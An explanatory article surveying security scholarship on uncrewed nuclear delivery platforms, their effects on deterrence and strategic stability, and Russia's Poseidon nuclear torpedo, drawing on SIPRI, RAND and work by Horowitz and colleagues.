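# Security scholars on nuclear-armed drones and strategic stability

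## What an uncrewed nuclear delivery platform is

An uncrewed nuclear delivery platform is an aircraft, submarine or other craft that carries a nuclear weapon with nobody aboard. Uncrewed aircraft with conventional missiles are common, but nuclear-armed states have kept people inside their bombers and missile submarines and at the controls of their land-based launchers. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of security scholars has asked how nuclear deterrence, which prevents attacks by threatening unbearable retaliation, would change if a state put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. A drone can stay on patrol longer than a crew can, which might make a nuclear force harder to destroy in a surprise attack. But nobody is aboard to intervene if the radio link fails or an intruder takes over the controls.

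The argument is easy to confuse with a better-known one about automating the decision to fire. The Soviet Perimeter system, which Western writers call Dead Hand, belongs to that debate. According to former Soviet officers, if its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. A state could build such a system and still put a crew in every bomber, or fly nuclear-armed drones and leave every launch order to its president.

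### Platforms, vehicles and who steers them

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green define a launch platform as the system that launches a nuclear weapon, whether a submarine, an aircraft, a missile launch facility with its control centre, or the truck that carries and fires a mobile missile. They define a delivery vehicle as the bomb, missile, torpedo or other device that takes the warhead from the launch point to the target and is not expected to return. A bomber is a launch platform, and the cruise missile it carries is a delivery vehicle. "Nuclear delivery platform", a common phrase in this literature, usually means the launch platform, not the delivery vehicle. Older works write "unmanned" or "uninhabited" for uncrewed.

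Delivery vehicles already fly without crews, so most of the novelty is in the platforms, especially their recoverability. A state can send them out and bring them home without attacking anyone. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) volume, treats recoverability as the property that separates drones from missiles and torpedoes. Leaders can send an uncrewed aircraft on patrol before deciding whether to use its weapon, so they have more time to think and may be able to call it back.

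An uncrewed craft may have a remote pilot or may run on its own software. Michael Horowitz, who contributed a chapter to Boulanin's volume, gives the MQ-9 Reaper, a US combat drone, as an example of remote piloting. Like a fighter jet, the Reaper has a pilot, but the pilot sits somewhere else, and the software that helps with take-off and landing resembles an airliner's autopilot. An autonomous nuclear platform would be a combat aircraft, bomber or submarine that carried an armed nuclear weapon and steered itself. Horowitz suggests that a state might want one if it feared that an enemy would hack its communications in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues note that if the communications link is cut, the owner can no longer recall the craft. It might still fly home on schedule, so the owner could recover it.

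There is no agreed threshold at which a drone counts as autonomous. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), SIPRI's final report on the subject, describes three ways to measure autonomy: by how far people take part in the task, by how well the machine controls its own behaviour and copes with uncertainty, and by which functions it performs alone. A drone can also change category in mid-flight, because militaries can program a remotely piloted aircraft to fly itself home if it loses its link. Autonomous systems need not use the machine learning behind recent artificial intelligence. By "autonomous", Horowitz and colleagues mostly mean older software that follows if-then rules written by people.

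### Four hard cases

The definitions work well for a Reaper with a nuclear bomb, which no state is known to have built, but less well for the weapons that states have built or planned.

| Weapon | Platform or vehicle | Can it come back? | What steers it once under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed Reaper (hypothetical) | Launch platform | Yes | A remote pilot |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | Delivery vehicle | No | Onboard guidance |
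| Cruise missile that can loiter | Delivery vehicle | No, but it can wait before striking | Onboard guidance, with a link for the strike order |
| Optionally crewed bomber | Launch platform | Yes | A crew, a remote pilot or software |
| Poseidon | Sources differ | Unclear | Mainly onboard software |

An intercontinental missile fits much of the description of a drone, although nobody calls it one. It carries a nuclear warhead with no one aboard, and after launch it holds its course and navigates to its assigned target without human help. Boulanin describes such missiles as already autonomous in practice. Autonomy alone therefore cannot define the new weapons, since a missile in flight has more of it than a remotely piloted bomber would. Boulanin and colleagues observe that even crewed bombers and submarines operate autonomously from headquarters once they are under way, because an enemy might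 intercept their communications. Boulanin concludes that the military value of nuclear-armed drones would come mainly from physical qualities such as endurance and reach. He also allows that some one-way weapons may have an abort function, which would spare the target but not save the weapon.

A cruise missile that can circle while it waits for permission to strike blurs the distinction between recoverable and one-way systems. Horowitz and colleagues raise the case in a footnote, citing a March 2019 speech by the US official Christopher Ford. The missile is a delivery vehicle because it does not return, but its launch no longer means that an attack is imminent. Recoverable systems can normally return and also give their operators the chance to decide against attacking after launch. This missile offers only that chance, which is probably the more valuable of the two in a crisis. The chance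 lasts only as long as the fuel, after which the operators must either strike or ditch a nuclear warhead. A nuclear engine could in principle extend the wait considerably, and in 2020 Boulanin and colleagues listed a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, among the weapons that Russia was reportedly developing.

A bomber that can fly with or without a crew, as the US B-21 Raider reportedly can, is hard to classify as crewed or uncrewed. An air force could fly it without a crew on conventional missions and put a crew aboard whenever it carried nuclear weapons. Whether it counts as an uncrewed nuclear platform therefore depends on the mission, and a rival could not learn how many such platforms existed by counting aircraft. Similarly, the experimental combat drones that Boulanin names as theoretically capable of nuclear strikes (Northrop Grumman's X-47B, Dassault's nEUROn and BAE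 Systems' Taranis) would each become an uncrewed nuclear platform once a state loaded it with a nuclear weapon.

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed undersea weapon, formerly known as Status-6, is the hardest to classify. The US Defense Department's 2018 nuclear policy review called it a torpedo, while President Vladimir Putin called it an unmanned underwater vehicle. Horowitz and colleagues class it as a delivery vehicle, but in his SIPRI chapter, published the same year, Horowitz discussed it among delivery platforms and wrote that it could wait off an adversary's coast indefinitely. Under a strict reading of the definitions, Poseidon fits "delivery vehicle" better, because a launch platform has to launch something and Poseidon carries its own warhead to the target.

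If Poseidon travels straight from launch to target, it is a very long-range torpedo. If it can lie in wait and obey an order to return, it acts more like a submarine on patrol, and the arguments about patrolling drones apply to it. Horowitz and colleagues leave open whether it can be recalled and point out that radio works poorly underwater. Boulanin and colleagues note that nobody can remotely operate a long-range craft in deep water, so Poseidon's autonomy is weak evidence that Russia trusts software with nuclear weapons.

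### Strategic stability and the ways to lose it

The dispute over these weapons depends on a few terms, most of them from the Cold War. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Two states that each keep missile submarines hidden at sea come close to it, because neither can attack without facing retaliation. Boulanin and colleagues also require that no state has a reason to build up its nuclear forces. They record broader definitions too, such as the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. Both the narrow and the broad sense remain in use, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, presents them together. The choice of definition can affect whether a weapon counts as stabilizing. A drone that would survive a surprise attack supports stability in the narrow sense, but if it patrols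 close to a rival's coast, it may also undermine stability in the broad sense by making a clash more likely.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A submarine at sea can provide it even if an enemy destroys the missile silos at home. An uncrewed submarine can reassure its owner in this way and still alarm other states. Boulanin and colleagues include uncrewed submarines among the survivable systems that could give a major nuclear power more confidence in its deterrent. *Out of the Loop Again* reports that the US analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin worry that underwater nuclear-armed drones, like hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, cut the time available to respond to a first strike.

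Positive human control, which Horowitz and colleagues also call nuclear surety, is the assurance that a nuclear weapon is used only when authorised people order it. A bomber's crew provides part of this assurance because they can disconnect a compromised system by hand. The political scientist Scott Sagan described the conflict between surety and readiness as the "always-never dilemma": a nuclear force must always be able to launch at a moment's notice but must never allow an accidental or unauthorised launch. He judged it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full.

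A conflict can escalate without anyone having wanted a nuclear war when control or judgement fails. Accidental escalation starts with an unintended act. For example, a software fault might send a nuclear-armed drone over a border, and the neighbour might respond by bombing the drone's base. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that crosses a threshold the actor did not know about. A state might move its drones closer to a rival as a warning, and the rival might mistake this for the start of an attack. In catalytic escalation, a third party causes the conflict to grow. Hackers might seize one state's drone and use it against another state, which then retaliates against the drone's owner. Horowitz and colleagues regard such a hijacking as a less likely, worst-case outcome.

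Boulanin and colleagues, writing for SIPRI, draw these lines differently. Following the political scientist Barry Posen, they define inadvertent escalation as the unintended result of a decision to fight a conventional war. That would include an air raid on a base that turned out to house nuclear-armed drones, but not a misread patrol in peacetime. They also class unauthorised use as accidental escalation, which would probably include the use of a hijacked drone. A risk described as inadvertent in one work may therefore have another name, or none, in the other.

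### How scholars produced the main works

The literature is small. In 2016, Alexander Velez-Green argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the nuclear mission should keep its human crews. In May and June 2017, RAND, a US policy research organisation, held workshops with specialists in nuclear security and artificial intelligence and with people from government and industry, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn wrote the resulting paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). According to Defense One, it stressed the danger that artificial intelligence would help one state find and target another's nuclear weapons, a problem related to arming drones but distinct from it.

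SIPRI also held regional workshops for experts in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo in February 2019, followed by a transregional one in New York. The 2019 volume that Boulanin edited grew out of the Stockholm workshop, and the 2020 report combined discussions at all four workshops with open-source research on eight nuclear-armed states.

Horowitz and colleagues base their argument on deterrence theory and on accidents with other machines. In 2003 the crews of US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting mistaken signals from their automated radars. In 2007 eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation when they crossed the international date line, and in 2011 a US stealth drone came down in Iran. The crash in Iran is the closest parallel because the aircraft was uncrewed and its operators failed to bring it home. The Patriot crews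 deferred to a machine, which is a different failure from having nobody aboard.

Agreement among these works is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are not fully independent. Horowitz contributed to both the SIPRI work and the 2019 paper, and the SIPRI publications cite that paper, or an earlier draft of it, for the benefits of long endurance. The Carnegie Corporation of New York helped fund both projects. None of the authors had a deployed nuclear-armed drone to observe, and Boulanin and colleagues call their scenarios speculative.

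## Whether nuclear-armed drones on patrol would make deterrence safer

An air force keeps most of its bombers on the ground, where a surprise attack can destroy them. Aircraft in flight are much harder to hit, so a state that always has some armed bombers in the air can expect a few to survive and retaliate. Advocates of nuclear-armed drones argue that more of the force could escape a first strike because drones can stay in the air for so long. Drones can also circle near a rival for days as a sign of resolve, and their owner can bring them home if the crisis passes. Leaders who trusted such a force to survive would have less reason to fire early for fear of losing it.

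### How long an armed drone could stay up

Horowitz and colleagues compare the longest B-2 bomber missions, which lasted 40 hours, with uncrewed flights of 80 hours. They add that a drone able to refuel in the air could stay up for several days, until it ran short of engine lubricant or a part failed. They also cite the 64-day record for a refuelled aircraft, but this gives their case little support because it comes from a 1958 flight by a Cessna 172, a crewed light aircraft.

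Boulanin gives the record for an uncrewed aircraft as 26 days, set in 2018 by Airbus's solar-powered Zephyr. Its makers reported a 67-day flight in 2025, and Move the Needle's *Sky-high ambitions* (2026) says it flies for months at a time. But a Zephyr could not carry a nuclear bomb. The whole aircraft weighs about 75 kilograms, while a B61, the standard US nuclear bomb for tactical aircraft, weighs more than 300. Most of the other long flights of 2026 also involved craft built for light equipment. Sceye (2026), a US company, announced a round trip between the United States and Japan by its stratospheric platform, which carries telephone equipment. The trip took about a month, according to Move the Needle. Kardoudi (2026), in *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours*, describes a solar aircraft with an 18-metre wingspan that was still flying after more than 80 hours.

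Drones big enough to carry a nuclear bomb have stayed airborne for days, not months. The Orion, a surveillance drone that can carry several hundred kilograms of equipment, made the 80-hour flights that Horowitz and colleagues cite. The Skydweller, a much larger solar drone whose makers advertise a similar payload, stayed up for 192 hours and 14 minutes in 2026. Werner (2026) reports in *Heroic Final Flight Of The Skydweller Drone Lasted Eight Days* that it then went down after a storm and sank in the Gulf of Mexico. If it had been carrying a nuclear weapon, the weapon would have ended up on the seabed.

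An armed drone could therefore realistically stay airborne for three to eight days, two to five times as long as a B-2 mission. The Orion and the Skydweller are also slow and easy to shoot down. Stealthy combat drones such as the X-47B would have a better chance against air defences, but they can stay airborne for only hours without refuelling.

A permanent patrol does not require long flights. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock by rotating aircraft and crews. Drones would mainly make such a patrol cheaper. In a chapter of Boulanin's volume, the air-power analyst Justin Bronk notes that Britain had about 145 Typhoon combat aircraft but could generally send only about 55 to the front line, partly because pilots need aircraft to train on. A fleet of drones that fly themselves would, in theory, need no aircraft set aside for pilot training. The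 saving would matter most to states with small nuclear forces. But Horowitz and colleagues warn that cheaper drones are less likely to survive an enemy's defences, and survival is the reason for having them.

### Signalling and recall

Horowitz and colleagues expect endurance to help with signalling too, since a government could keep drones near a rival for longer than it could keep bombers. But the strength of a signal depends partly on what the sender risks. Flying a crewed bomber near a hostile border risks lives, while flying a drone there risks only money unless the rival knows that it carries a nuclear weapon, and the rival may be unable to tell. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one look much the same from outside, and that a radar operator may be unable to distinguish an armed drone from one that carries only sensors.

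Patrols close to a rival would also cut the rival's warning time. Bronk raises a related problem with conventionally armed combat drones. China, Russia, North Korea and Pakistan rely heavily on ground-based air defences to protect their most important sites. If drones could get through those defences, he argues, such states might feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them. So patrols might push a rival's leaders to act sooner, even if the owner's leaders had less reason to hurry.

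The main authors disagree most sharply about the ability to recall a drone. Boulanin counts it as a benefit because it buys time. Horowitz and colleagues consider it a danger because it lets a government send drones out armed day after day, whereas a missile stays in its silo or submarine until someone orders an attack. In their view, such patrols effectively leave the decision to start a nuclear war to some mixture of radio links and onboard software.

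Much of this disagreement comes from what each side compares the drone with. Unlike a ballistic missile, a drone can be recalled after launch, which gives leaders an extra chance to stop an attack. This is no advantage over a crewed bomber, which can also be recalled and whose crew can turn back even if the radio fails. Recall helps only in a crisis, while armed patrols carry a risk every day that the drones fly. Replacing missiles on high alert with drones might make a state safer, but replacing bombers parked on the ground would add a risk that the state did not have before.

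Horowitz and colleagues probably go too far in describing a patrol as a delegated decision. A coded lock on the warhead, like those the United States has used since the 1960s, could stop the drone's software from arming the weapon until the leadership sent the code. But the code would have to reach the drone by radio while the enemy was trying to jam the signal.

### Depending on a radio link

A bomber's crew can disconnect a compromised system, refuse an order that makes no sense, or fly home without instructions. A drone's owner must rely on the communications link and the software. Bronk explains that satellite links are comparatively easy to jam or fake, because the satellite is far away and the jammer can be close. A remotely piloted aircraft can even lose contact by manoeuvring too sharply. He also expects attacks on satellites early in a nuclear exchange.

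To protect the drone from hacking, the owner could cut the communications link and let it fly itself, as Horowitz suggested in his 2019 SIPRI chapter. But in a paper finished later that year, Horowitz and his colleagues note that hackers would have other ways in. They could plant malicious software through the computers that ground staff use for maintenance, or get to the aircraft itself. The owner would therefore lose the ability to recall the drone and gain only partial protection.

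Designers would also have to decide what a drone should do if it lost contact. If it flew home, which is the usual safeguard, an enemy could jam the patrol to force it back and then bomb the drones on their runways. If it kept circling, its owner could neither recall it nor order it to retaliate until contact returned. If it attacked after a long enough silence, it would be an airborne version of the Soviet Dead Hand. Crewed bombers can lose contact too, but their crews can seek instructions from other sources and judge for themselves what the silence means.

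Sources disagree about how the US lost an RQ-170 Sentinel stealth drone in Iran in 2011, so the case does not settle how serious these dangers are. Horowitz and colleagues write that the drone crashed, and use the case to show that encrypted links and automatic return cannot guarantee control. Bronk writes that Iran captured it by overriding the command link. Both rely on news reports, and neither cites a technical investigation. The case supports the fear of accidents if the drone malfunctioned, and the fear of hijacking if Iran took control of it, although a hijacker would still have to defeat any locks on the warhead to use a captured nuclear weapon.

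Bronk reaches different conclusions for conventional and nuclear missions. In a major conventional war, he argues, combat drones must be able to find and attack targets without real-time control, "almost by logical necessity", because the enemy would jam them. An operator could still authorize them to fire whenever the link worked. For nuclear missions, however, he sees strong arguments for keeping pilots rather than relying on drones that can act alone, because human understanding of a confusing situation has prevented disaster more than once.

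### What the crews added at Palomares and Thule

Two accidents from the years of airborne alert give a rough test of how much a crew helps. In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its tanker while refuelling above Palomares in southern Spain. Seven of the eleven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium over farmland. Another bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover it.

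In January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of another B-52 near Thule air base in Greenland. The crew bailed out, and the bomber flew on with nobody aboard until it hit the sea ice. The explosives in its four bombs went off and spread plutonium. The United States ended its airborne alert flights soon afterwards.

The crews at Palomares and Thule both lost control of their weapons. The design of the bombs, not anything the airmen did, prevented a nuclear explosion. At Thule the crew's presence even contributed to the accident, because the fire started in seat cushions that someone had put near a heating vent. A drone would not have had that fire, but it could easily have collided with a tanker, as the bomber did at Palomares. Drones that relied on refuelling to stay up for a week would have to meet tankers repeatedly.

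These accidents are therefore better evidence against armed patrols than against removing the crew. Nobody tried to hijack either bomber or sent its crew a doubtful order, so the accidents do not test the strongest reasons for having a crew. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer usually cited as an example of human judgement preventing a nuclear war, was at a warning centre on the ground when he decided in 1983 that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. A state that flew drones could still keep people like him, as well as remote pilots who might refuse an order. But only a crew on board can reach the controls and use its judgement when the link has failed.

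### Shooting down a drone or misreading one

Bronk leaves open whether shooting down a drone would be slightly less escalatory than shooting down a crewed aircraft, but more likely to happen. There is some evidence that it would be less escalatory. In December 2016 China seized a US underwater drone and returned it about a week later. Boulanin and colleagues report that relations did not suffer much, and are certain that the capture of a crewed submarine would have gone differently. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

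The overall risk depends on both parts of Bronk's question. If, for illustration, attacks on drones were four times as frequent as attacks on crewed aircraft, and each was half as likely to start a war, the total danger would double. Nobody has measured the real numbers. The 2016 and 2019 cases are also a poor guide to the loss of a nuclear-armed drone, because its owner could not treat the loss as purely financial and might use force to recover the warhead or destroy the wreck.

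In the fourth chapter of their 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues describe several ways in which artificial intelligence could help start a nuclear war. They warn that humans would be more likely to lose control of nuclear-armed drones through malfunction, hacking or false signals, which could lead to accidental use. But their worked example of accidental escalation involves early warning rather than drones. In this modern version of the Petrov case, a machine-learning system wrongly reports an attack and commanders have minutes to respond.

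Drones appear in the scholars' scenarios for inadvertent escalation, which depend on a mistake by the other side. A state might mistake a surveillance drone for an armed one, or suspect that a conventionally armed drone was carrying a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, sensors near the Russian naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert, and the United States notices and does the same. The object is a surveillance craft that a non-nuclear US ally has lost control of without telling anyone.

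The experts at SIPRI's workshops did not think either kind of mistake would cause a nuclear war by itself, at least in the near term. They worried most about Russia and the United States, which keep nuclear forces on alert, and about underwater craft, which are hard to identify. They thought the danger was remote in South Asia, partly because India and Pakistan had only begun to adopt armed drones. That reason no longer holds, since the two countries attacked each other with large numbers of drones in May 2025, though the fighting stopped after four days without nuclear use. None of these scenarios requires a nuclear-armed drone, but if states did put nuclear weapons on drones, it would be more reasonable to suspect that an unidentified drone was carrying one.

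### Horowitz's view in 2026

In 2019 Horowitz judged that autonomous nuclear platforms generally seemed risky. He returned to the subject after two years in the US Defense Department, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) he argues that there is too little evidence to decide whether nuclear-armed drones would make deterrence safer. Leaders who trust artificial intelligence too much might deploy drones that are prone to accidents and have nobody aboard to make a judgement in a crisis. But a country with few nuclear weapons might retaliate more reliably with drones that could stay on patrol for months, and he writes that these might "arguably enhance" strategic stability.

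This is mainly a change of emphasis. The 2019 paper already listed a more secure second strike among the possible benefits, and the 2026 article still names the loss of human control as the main danger. The newer element is Horowitz's account of how trust in a technology develops. He expects people to overrate a new technology at first, trust it too little after disappointments, and only later judge it accurately. On that account, the danger is greatest if a state arms its drones while people still overrate them. Better software would reduce some kinds of accident, but it could not give anyone physical access to a drone in flight.

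Horowitz also expects most countries, with Russia as a large exception, to avoid these weapons if they think they would lose control over them. This suggests that few states will build nuclear-armed drones, but it does not show that the drones would be safe if they did. His case for a more reliable second strike assumes bombers that stay up for weeks or months, well beyond the eight days the Skydweller flew before it sank. The argument fits uncrewed submarines better, since they do not need power to stay up.

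## Why Russia developed the Poseidon torpedo and how it affects deterrence

Russia designed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo at least 20 metres long, to cross an ocean and explode on an enemy's coast. The government says it has tested the weapon, but as of late October 2026 it was still preparing to put Poseidon on combat duty. The torpedo is the closest any major nuclear power has come to the weapons that scholars worry about.

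### What Russia has built and tested

In November 2015, Russian television showed a lingering shot of a supposedly secret briefing slide about an "Oceanic Multipurpose System Status-6". Most Western observers concluded that the leak was deliberate, according to Geist and Lohn. Putin confirmed the project in a speech on 1 March 2018. Horowitz and colleagues report that he described it as a response to US missile defences, for use against aircraft carrier groups or coastal targets. Russia had begun building a submarine to carry the weapon in July 2014, writes Nilsen (2026) in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*.

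The published performance figures are Russian claims or outsiders' estimates, and they vary most on speed. The slide, as reproduced by Geist and Lohn, lists a maximum range of 10,000 kilometres, a maximum depth of 1,000 metres and a top speed of 185 km/h (100 knots). Geist and Lohn assume about 100 km/h (54 knots), while Horowitz and colleagues use 70 knots. Мамров's *Главком ВМФ подтвердил наличие на флоте носителя беспилотников "Посейдон"* (2026), on the website of Russian state television, repeats a claim of 200 km/h. The power needed to push a body through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a torpedo would need about six times as much power to reach 100 knots as to reach 54. The highest speeds are therefore the most doubtful. Western analysts suspect that Russia exaggerates the weapon's abilities in general, according to Noviny.sk's *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk. Na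 palube má niesť šesť jadrových torpéd* (2026).

In late October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that, for the first time, the weapon's reactor had started and run "for a certain period of time". The announcement included no speed or distance, so, if true, it shows that the reactor works but not whether the weapon could cross the Atlantic.

The submarine *Belgorod* has carried Poseidon into Arctic waters for tests. The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class designed for the weapon, was due to enter service in 2020 but left the shipyard for its first sea trials on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs that Nilsen cites. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons and will join the Pacific Fleet. Russia began building a second submarine, the *Orenburg*, in 2025 and plans a third.

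In July 2026 Putin said that work on Poseidon was in its final stage and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty (Петров, *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство*, 2026). Tests were still under way three months later. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, drawing on the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reported that the navy might receive the *Khabarovsk* within one or two years (*核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌*, 2026). The experts it cites expect the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030.

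### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Horowitz and colleagues expect the states least sure of their second-strike capability to accept the riskiest automation. A government that expects to lose most of its missiles in a surprise attack may decide that an uncrewed weapon is worth the risk of accidents, while one that trusts its nuclear forces to survive would gain little by taking that risk.

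Geist and Lohn's RAND paper suggests one source of this fear. Some states protect their land-based missiles by moving them around on trucks, which artificial intelligence might help an enemy find. At one of RAND's workshops, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. Another group disagreed, because the state under surveillance could feed the software misleading data. Geist and Lohn argue that whether states believe the tracking works may matter as much as whether it does, since a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". States that lost confidence in their existing forces might turn to unfamiliar weapons, and Geist and Lohn present Poseidon as the most extreme example so far.

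Warhead and interceptor numbers give Russia little reason for such fear. It has roughly 1,700 strategic warheads deployed on missiles and at bomber bases, while the United States had 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles in 2025. If a US first strike destroyed nine-tenths of the Russian warheads and every interceptor stopped one more, about 125 would still get through. The insecurity explanation therefore fits Russia only if its leaders fear future US weapons or greatly overrate present ones.

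Explaining Poseidon by Russian insecurity risks being circular if Poseidon is also the proof of that insecurity. But there is some separate evidence of Russian concern. Moscow has objected to US missile defences since 2002, when the United States left the treaty limiting them. 凤凰网 also notes that the idea of a giant thermonuclear torpedo dates from the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had no missiles that could reach the United States. Neither fact rules out a less strategic motive, such as the interest of design bureaus and shipyards in a large contract.

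Poseidon also makes more sense as a response to missile defence than to the tracking of mobile missile launchers. The torpedo passes underneath missile defences, but a submarine has to carry it to sea first. Russia has one or two submarines for the job and far more mobile launchers. If Russian leaders mainly feared that an enemy would find those launchers, it would be odd to put the replacement weapons on so few vessels.

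North Korea fits the insecurity explanation better. It has a small arsenal, and South Korea openly plans to strike its leadership in a war. In March 2023 North Korean state media announced a nuclear-capable underwater drone called Haeil, meaning "tsunami", for attacks on ports and naval groups. In April they reported that a version called Haeil-2 had covered 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours. The South Korean military has said the North's claims about the drone are probably exaggerated. In SIPRI's second volume, which Lora Saalman edited in 2019, contributors already expected long-endurance craft to appeal to weaker nuclear states because such craft are more likely to survive an attack.

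North Korea's Haeil drone would be a poor weapon for retaliation. The reported test implies an average speed of about 14 km/h (less than 8 knots), slow enough for almost any warship to overtake. The country's mobile missiles could reach the same ports in minutes. The drone may be more useful for forcing South Korea and its allies to spend money on defending their harbours.

The United States is the clearest case of restraint. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said he wanted the new B-21 bomber to have a crew, particularly because it would also have a nuclear role. In an earlier plan, the Air Force doubted that uncrewed aircraft could carry out nuclear strikes without new safeguards. Horowitz and colleagues link this caution to American confidence in existing forces, but the caution may also reflect a military culture that strongly values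 positive human control.

Britain is a harder test of the idea that insecurity makes uncrewed nuclear weapons more attractive, because it relies on a single submarine at sea at any time and still keeps a crew aboard. Insecurity may have this effect, but the size of a government's arsenal does not show how insecure it feels or how it will respond.

### Intimidation as a motive

Russia may also value Poseidon because it frightens people. In July 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said Moscow should make living conditions in Britain as hard as possible and that Poseidon was the best means of doing so (Захарова, 2026, *На Западе слова Путина о "Посейдоне" восприняли как предупреждение*). The remark is better evidence of how Russian officials use the weapon now than of why they ordered it more than a decade ago.

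In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz used an experiment to test whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that a computer would launch the attack automatically if it detected the intervention. The others read that people would control the launch.

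Automation made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. Politicians facing the automated threat were nine points more likely to support backing down, but they did not, on average, find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may have made them less certain of the danger and therefore more cautious. The nine-point gap is statistically weak. If the researchers divided the politicians evenly into groups of about 50, chance alone could produce a gap that large.

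Respondents also had to accept that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies that it had such a system without showing them the software, and it would have a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think governments would be most tempted to automate if they feared losing their leadership in a surprise attack or were losing a conventional war. Fear of a surprise attack fits the insecurity explanation, but losing a conventional war is a further motive that has little to do with surviving a first strike.

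The experiment concerned an automated decision to launch, so it has limited bearing on Poseidon. As far as outsiders know, Russia's leaders would still decide whether to fire one. A launched Poseidon would resemble the automated threat only if nobody could call it back.

### What Poseidon adds to Russia's deterrent

Horowitz and colleagues accept that a weapon immune to missile defences might reassure Russian leaders and so make a nuclear war slightly less likely. They expect the gain to be marginal, because a torpedo can attack only coasts and ships, not missile silos, inland command centres or the bunkers where American leaders would shelter. If Russia's war plans require it to threaten those targets, it still needs missiles that can get past US defences.

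That reasoning depends on what a government thinks it must be able to destroy. About 40 per cent of Americans live in coastal counties, and the threat of losing New York and Los Angeles would probably deter any president. By that standard, Poseidon could be an adequate deterrent by itself. But Russia's missiles already pose the same threat, so the torpedo would add little unless the United States built a far better missile shield.

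A "massive" warhead, as Putin described it, also makes Poseidon unsuitable for a limited nuclear strike. Such a strike is meant to shock an enemy into stopping a war without provoking all-out retaliation. Destroying a port city would be more likely to provoke that retaliation. Horowitz and colleagues also consider a smaller warhead, but even that could look like the start of an all-out attack if it hit a city or a major base.

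The scholars see more scope for limited use of Poseidon at sea. If Russia threatened to sink an aircraft carrier with a nuclear torpedo, NATO might hold back, or it might promise to respond in kind. In the second case, Poseidon would have made a nuclear exchange more plausible. Greater confidence in its deterrent could also make Russia bolder in conventional conflicts, a problem strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

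Horowitz and colleagues add in a footnote that a nuclear torpedo may be worth much more where enough of an enemy's main targets lie near the sea, or where fallout from a coastal explosion could reach them. Britain is an obvious candidate, since nowhere in the country is much more than 110 kilometres from the coast and its nuclear-armed submarines share a base on a Scottish sea loch. South Korea and Japan, the most likely targets of Haeil, have many of their largest cities on the coast. Even though such a weapon hardly changes the balance between Russia and the United States, it could therefore matter a good deal elsewhere.

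### A strike that takes days to arrive

An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Poseidon, traveling at 70 knots, would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. It would need about 57 hours from Bear Island, at the western edge of the Barents Sea, and about 10.5 hours from near Bermuda.

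These times are probably somewhat too long, because the paper's distances seem to be in ordinary miles, which are about 13 per cent shorter than the nautical miles used to measure speed in knots. The paper puts Bermuda 750 miles from New York, which is close to the real distance in ordinary miles. The distance in nautical miles is about 660. The table gives the times calculated with each unit, and also the times at 56 knots, a lower speed that SIPRI reports and that is close to Geist and Lohn's estimate.

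| Launch point | Distance to New York | 70 knots, as published | 56 knots, same method | 70 knots, corrected | 56 knots, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 miles | 41 hours | 52 hours | 36 hours | 45 hours |
| Bear Island | 4,000 miles | 57 hours | 71 hours | 50 hours | 62 hours |
| Near Bermuda | 750 miles | 10.5 hours | 13 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |

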